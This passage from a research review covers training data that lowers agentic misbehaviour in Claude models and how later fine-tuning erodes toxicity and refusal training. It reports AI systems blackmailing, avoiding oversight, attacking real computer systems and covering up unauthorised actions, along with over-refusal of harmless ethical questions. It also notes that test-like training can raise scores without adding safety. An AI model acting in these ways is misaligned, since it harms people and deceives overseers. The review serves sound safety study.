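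The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios. The researchers generated about 10,000 in which the assistant has an unethical way to reach its goal and doesn't take it. They then tried other data. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on the three tests for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
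| The same kind of scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% or less |

Showing a model the right action thousands of times helped surprisingly little. To get responses with more ethical reasoning, the researchers gave extra instructions to the model that wrote them, such as to be open about its uncertainty and respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training.

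In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. The assistant only has to give good advice. This data is much less like the tests, but it worked as well as a test-like dataset 28 times its size. It also led to the best overall result on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenarios didn't improve results on the separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it improves test results without making the model much safer, so the test is no longer a useful warning.

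But the advice data's results also depended on the last step of preparing it, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, worse than the 15% from plain test-like data. The test-like responses weren't rewritten this way, so comparing the two datasets doesn't separate the effect of the situations from the effect of better responses.

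The researchers also trained base models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well, followed by ordinary chat data. This is a form of continued pre-training, similar to training on the synthetic documents in *Alignment Pretraining*. A large set of these documents and stories cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, even though the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In tests on a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

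The documents a model is trained on can also affect how it generalises from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents that discuss different sets of principles, then gave them identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values.

Better training data reduced misbehaviour in situations unlike the training examples, but developers still can't count on it to do so in every situation that matters. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mostly on older and smaller Claude models, don't fully understand why the documents work, and can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss. Seven months later, their colleague Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only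 in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

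## Does lower toxicity survive later training?

Developers often take a released model and train it further, for example to answer customers' questions or to work better in German. This can undo much of the earlier reduction in toxicity, even when the new data contains nothing toxic. Hawkins and colleagues found that toxicity rose in five of six models after one pass through an ordinary instruction dataset. Training a model to reason can also raise toxicity, though the published averages are less reliable than they look. Some simple precautions seem to help, but researchers have mostly tested them on harmful requests rather than toxic language.

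### One pass through Dolly

Dolly is a set of about 15,000 instructions and responses covering everyday tasks such as answering questions and summarising text. It barely lowered toxicity when researchers used it on a base model. Hawkins and colleagues used it on six models that Meta, Google and Microsoft had already tuned for release. They trained only a few added parameters (LoRA) on a single modest GPU, then repeated their earlier toxicity test. The table gives the percentage of toxic responses:

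| Model | Base model | As released | After Dolly | Severely toxic prompts, as released / after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 7.8 / 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 / 11.9 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0 | 1.1 | 8.8 | 1.5 / 14.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 1.1 / 10.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | Not released | 3.5 | 6.6 | 6.3 / 10.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Not released | 3.9 | 6.4 | 6.8 / 11.1 |

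Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2-2B lost most of the reduction in toxicity their developers had achieved, and Gemma-2B ended up more toxic than its own base model. Llama-2, which started with the highest toxicity rate, showed no credible change. Most of the extra toxic responses came from severely toxic prompts, but Gemma-2B's rate also rose on random prompts, from 0.5% to 3.7%.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest two explanations and a way to tell them apart. If a model forgets its safety training, its toxicity should return to the base model's rate. If it picks up patterns from the new data, all models tuned on Dolly should end up with similar rates. The six models' rates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before tuning and from 5.8% to 8.8% after, which seems to fit the second explanation better. Forgetting alone also can't explain why Gemma-2B ended up more toxic than its base model. But the four known base models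 already had fairly similar rates, so the results don't separate the two explanations well, and both could be partly right.

The study trained each model once, which makes the smaller changes less certain. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* repeated each of its training runs five times with different random seeds. After four passes through Dolly, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 73% to 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. A similar spread in toxicity wouldn't change the conclusion for Gemma-2B, but it could change the conclusion for the two Phi models.

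In the same study, Mistral-7B's responses when it complied with requests for hate speech became more toxic as it trained on Dolly. Llama refused less often, but the toxicity of its responses when it complied hardly changed. The researchers describe both models as instruction-tuned but link to the base versions, so this may not be a case of lost safety training.

### Models tuned by other developers

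Hawkins and colleagues also tested twelve popular models that people had made from the same six releases and shared on Hugging Face. Two of these had names indicating that their makers wanted fewer refusals. For the other ten, the results varied widely:

| Released model | Further-tuned version | Toxic responses before | Toxic responses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Guanaco | 6.3% | 6.0% |
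| Llama-3.1-8B | German | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Gemma-2B | Customer support | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2B | Orca | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | EZO | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | ORPO | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | Alpaca-style | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Italian | 3.9% | 4.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Japanese | 3.9% | 3.6% |

Toxicity rose in six models, with the two largest rises at 5.6 and 6.5 percentage points, and fell in four, by no more than 0.3 points. The purpose of the tuning doesn't help much in predicting the result. On severely toxic prompts, the German version of Llama-3.1 was credibly less toxic than the original (5.7% compared with 7.2%) and the Chinese version was credibly more toxic (10.2%).

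The researchers couldn't determine what caused the differences because they didn't know exactly what data or methods most of these developers had used. None of the models came with published safety results, so anyone who downloaded one would have had to test it to learn whether it was more toxic than the original.

### Turning a chat model into a reasoning model

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, which helps with problems such as mathematics. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* compares five instruction-tuned models with reasoning models that developers had made in three ways:

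- **Supervised training:** the model trains on written-out reasoning and solutions.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the model attempts problems and gets a reward for good answers.
- **Distillation:** the model trains on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

On toxic prompts with a neutral system prompt, the average Perspective score rose from 17.7% for the instruction-tuned models to 41.9% after supervised training and 31.4% after reinforcement learning. When the system prompt prohibited toxic output, the score rose from 13.5% to 40.9% after supervised training and 20.9% after reinforcement learning. Distilled models scored close to the instruction-tuned ones, at 20.3% with the neutral system prompt and 13.8% with the one prohibiting toxic output.

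These comparisons use the average of all five instruction-tuned models as the starting point for every method, although each method involved a different subset of them. Comparing each reasoning model with the baseline that the researchers paired it with changes the picture. Each cell gives the average score of the paired baselines and then of the reasoning models:

| Method | Neutral system prompt | Toxic output prohibited |
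|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 24.0% / 41.9% | 18.7% / 40.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 9.7% / 31.4% | 6.8% / 20.9% |
| Distillation | 20.0% / 20.3% | 15.6% / 13.8% |

With a neutral prompt, toxicity now rises more after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, the opposite of the paper's ranking. The distillation average combines very different results. Toxicity rose by more than 11 points in two of the four distilled models and fell by 17 and 5 points in the others.

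The choice of pairs is also questionable. The paper compares DeepScaleR, one of its three reinforcement learning models, with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. But according to *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, the developers trained DeepScaleR from the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which is also in the study. With a neutral prompt, the distilled model scored 23.3% and DeepScaleR scored 23.6%, so reinforcement learning had almost no effect on toxicity here.

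The researchers also tested a programming model to check that the increase wasn't specific to mathematics. It scored 23.9%, which they took as evidence that reinforcement learning itself was responsible. But Agentica's *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview* lists the same distilled model as its starting point, and this shared ancestor is a much simpler explanation for the similar scores. Even the distilled model doesn't descend from its supposed baseline, since OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* listing traces it to a mathematics version of Qwen.

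The main remaining evidence about reinforcement learning comes from two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models. Both scored around 35%, compared with 8.6% for their baseline. They appear to be separate releases rather than later versions of that baseline, so other differences in training could have contributed to the gap.

### Why the supervised models are better evidence

The supervised models allow a cleaner comparison. simplescaling's *s1.1-1.5B* describes the smallest one as a tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model the study compares it with. The training in this series is also very short. For the original 32-billion-parameter model, *s1* (2025) reports 315 updates with 16 examples each, or five passes through about 1,000 examples, which took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

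As with Dolly, the three supervised models in the toxicity study started with quite different average scores (12%, 33% and 27%) and finished close together (40%, 41% and 44%).

The models also became worse at following instructions about tone. Before the reasoning training, the average score was 47.5% when the system prompt encouraged toxic output and 18.7% when it prohibited it, a gap of 29 points. Afterwards the gap was only 8 points. InstructGPT's training had widened this kind of gap. The reasoning training reduced both benefits, leaving the models more toxic and less likely to be polite when told to be.

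Part of this may be general damage rather than a specific loss of safety training. The supervised models refused 83% of simple ethical questions on average and answered almost no questions about the news correctly. The smallest refused every ethical question when the prompt had no worked examples. Its developers hadn't evaluated it and recommended a larger version. These results are a good reason to test such a model before releasing it, but a well-executed conversion may do less harm than they suggest.

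### Measuring how far a model has moved

The researchers suspect that toxicity returned because reasoning training changes a model's behaviour so broadly. They measured the change with KL divergence, which InstructGPT's training penalised. They sampled responses from the reasoning model, divided each response's probability under that model by its probability under the instruction-tuned model, and averaged the logarithms of these ratios. A response that is 20 times as likely under the reasoning model has a log ratio of about 3.

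They did this for models with 1.5 billion parameters. On the toxicity prompts with a neutral system prompt, the divergence between the base model and the instruction-tuned model was 23. From the instruction-tuned model to the reasoning models, the divergence was 346 for reinforcement learning, 357 for distillation and 474 for supervised training. The supervised model also had the highest toxicity.

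This comparison is weaker than it seems because the divergence is summed over every token. If each token is twice as likely under the new model, a 50-token response contributes about 35 and a 500-token response about 347. The researchers acknowledge that modest changes per token can add up to a large total over long reasoning. Reporting the divergence per token would make the comparison fairer.

A large divergence also doesn't show whether a model's behaviour has improved or worsened. Safety training changes behaviour too, so a model that had become much politer could have a high score. The researchers call their analysis diagnostic, not causal, which seems right. A developer could use the measure to decide which models need more testing, but not in place of a toxicity test.

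### Do the leading models have the same problem?

The toxicity study covers open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Leading laboratories can train for safety after teaching a model to reason, or do both together. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, describes a second stage of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while also improving its reasoning. The supervised models in the toxicity study are closer to models trained without such a stage.

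So the averages are weak evidence of how toxic a leading laboratory's finished reasoning model is. They are more relevant to companies and individuals who tune open models themselves, often without the data or staff for another round of safety training.

The problem also occurs in larger models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that one pass of LoRA training on Dolly made Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters substantially more likely to give harmful answers. Removing parameters associated with harmful responses before training lowered the harmfulness score after training by 59% in the 14-billion-parameter model, but by only 32% in the larger one. The test measured how useful the answers would be for causing harm, not whether their language was abusive.

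### Why ordinary training might undo safety training

The most familiar explanation is that the model forgets. Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on a new one, and instruction datasets such as Dolly rarely give a model practice in declining requests. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) takes this view and adapts methods from continual learning, which studies how to teach models new tasks without making them forget old ones.

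The content of the new data also matters. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written itself. Training on these did far less harm than training on the original answers, and one pass through the Dolly version even made the model slightly safer. Because the model's own answers mostly reinforce its existing behaviour, the harm comes mainly from new answers that pull it away from that behaviour, rather than from updating the model at all.

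A third explanation is that safety training changes too little of the model. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises research suggesting that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response and a small share of the parameters. This fits the earlier finding that DPO leaves toxic vectors almost intact in a model's weights. If a refusal depends mostly on how the response begins, a small change that favours a helpful opening could remove the refusal.

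In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained every parameter of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca, making five passes through them. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 6% to 75%. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 7% to 64%. First training Llama on 10,000 additional safety examples cut its starting rate to zero, but the same 100 Alpaca examples still raised it to 60%.

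The training also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 69% to 55%, so it was rather aggressive. When the researchers used LoRA instead, Llama complied with only 2% of harmful requests after 100 examples, and its MMLU score barely changed. But LoRA gave less protection with more data, and after 5,000 examples Llama complied with 45% of harmful requests and Qwen with 9%. This helps explain why Hawkins and colleagues saw large effects from LoRA with 15,000 examples.

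Guo and colleagues argue that the model still recognises harmful requests after this training but no longer refuses them. They looked at which words each layer favoured for the start of the response. Signs of a refusal still grew stronger through the network, but signs of a helpful answer grew even stronger.

The researchers also copied the internal state after the final layer from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. This doesn't show that the final layer caused the problem, because the final state determines the next token almost by itself. Copying it would restore the refusal wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

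The ease of repair is better evidence. After training on 100 ordinary examples, 10 safety examples were enough to reduce compliance with harmful requests to zero, and after 5,000 ordinary examples, 50 were enough. Even without retraining, forcing the response to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut compliance from 60% to 2% in the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples. The phrase contains no information about what is harmful, so the model must have kept some of that knowledge.

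Guo and colleagues checked the repaired models only on general benchmarks, so their results don't show whether the quick repair also makes models refuse harmless requests that look dangerous. Kim and Kim's experiments suggest that training on stock refusals could make a model refuse many such requests.

### Leaving the safety prompt out of training

Many developers put a safety prompt before the user's message to tell the model to be respectful and avoid harmful content. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that it is safer to leave this prompt out during further training and add it only when people use the model.

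They trained the chat version of Llama-2-7B on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, with and without a safety prompt. They then gave it new mathematics problems and 400 direct requests for harmful help. A response counted as harmful if GPT-4 gave it the worst of five ratings:

| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | Harmful responses | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics training | Yes | 0% | 6.5% |
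| No | No | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| Yes | No | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| No | Yes | 1.1% | 30.0% |

Using the safety prompt both during and after training led to more harmful responses than never using it. Adding it only after training cut the rate of harmful responses from 18.1% to 1.1%, but lowered the mathematics score by 3.5 percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate fell from 27% to 4.5%, with almost no loss in mathematics. For Llama-2 trained on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, it fell from 21.5% to 2.5%.

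A likely reason is that a model learns to associate the exact format of its training prompts with helpful answers. If every mathematics problem comes after the safety prompt, the model learns to answer whatever follows that text. If the safety prompt is left out of training, it may keep more of its original effect. But changing the format doesn't always help. A model trained with a plain chat format gave harmful responses 20.5% of the time when the researchers switched to Alpaca's format, and 11% when they kept the plain one. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their method works.

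The method requires almost no resources, and a company that controls the prompt in its own product can easily use it. It is less certain to work for toxicity. In the reasoning study, a system prompt that prohibited toxic output barely affected the supervised models, though nobody has tested whether using a different prompt format during their training would have helped.

Skipping the extra training may sometimes be the safest choice. Lyu and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment, tuning the Llama-2 chat model on Alpaca, and the model's AlpacaEval score didn't improve. A developer who adds general instruction data to a model that already follows instructions may take on a safety risk for no benefit.

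### Adding safety examples to the new data

Safety examples can help during later training as well as in the first round of instruction tuning. Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues to the mathematics data. Without a safety prompt in either stage, harmful responses to direct requests fell from 11% to 0.25%, and the model still learned the mathematics.

The test requests were similar in style to the safety examples, so the researchers also wrote 100 that were not. Each began like a school mathematics problem and ended with a harmful request. In one, Billy works out how much beer to buy for a party, then wants to write a post urging his friends to turn it into a drunk-driving competition. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses to these disguised requests:

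| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | Mathematics data only | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 22% | 14% |
| Yes | Yes | 38% | 12% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 4% |

Before the mathematics training, the model gave harmful responses to 4% of these requests without a safety prompt and none with one. The safety examples helped with these requests, but much less than with direct ones. Adding the safety prompt only after training worked better than the examples, and combining the two methods made little difference beyond that. Each figure comes from a single run with 100 requests, so the gap between 4% and 5% is too small to be meaningful.

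Disguised requests for harmful help are quite different from the half-finished insults in RealToxicityPrompts, so safety examples that teach a model to refuse such requests may do little to stop it from continuing an insult. Repeating the Dolly experiment with each of these precautions and measuring toxicity again would test this directly.
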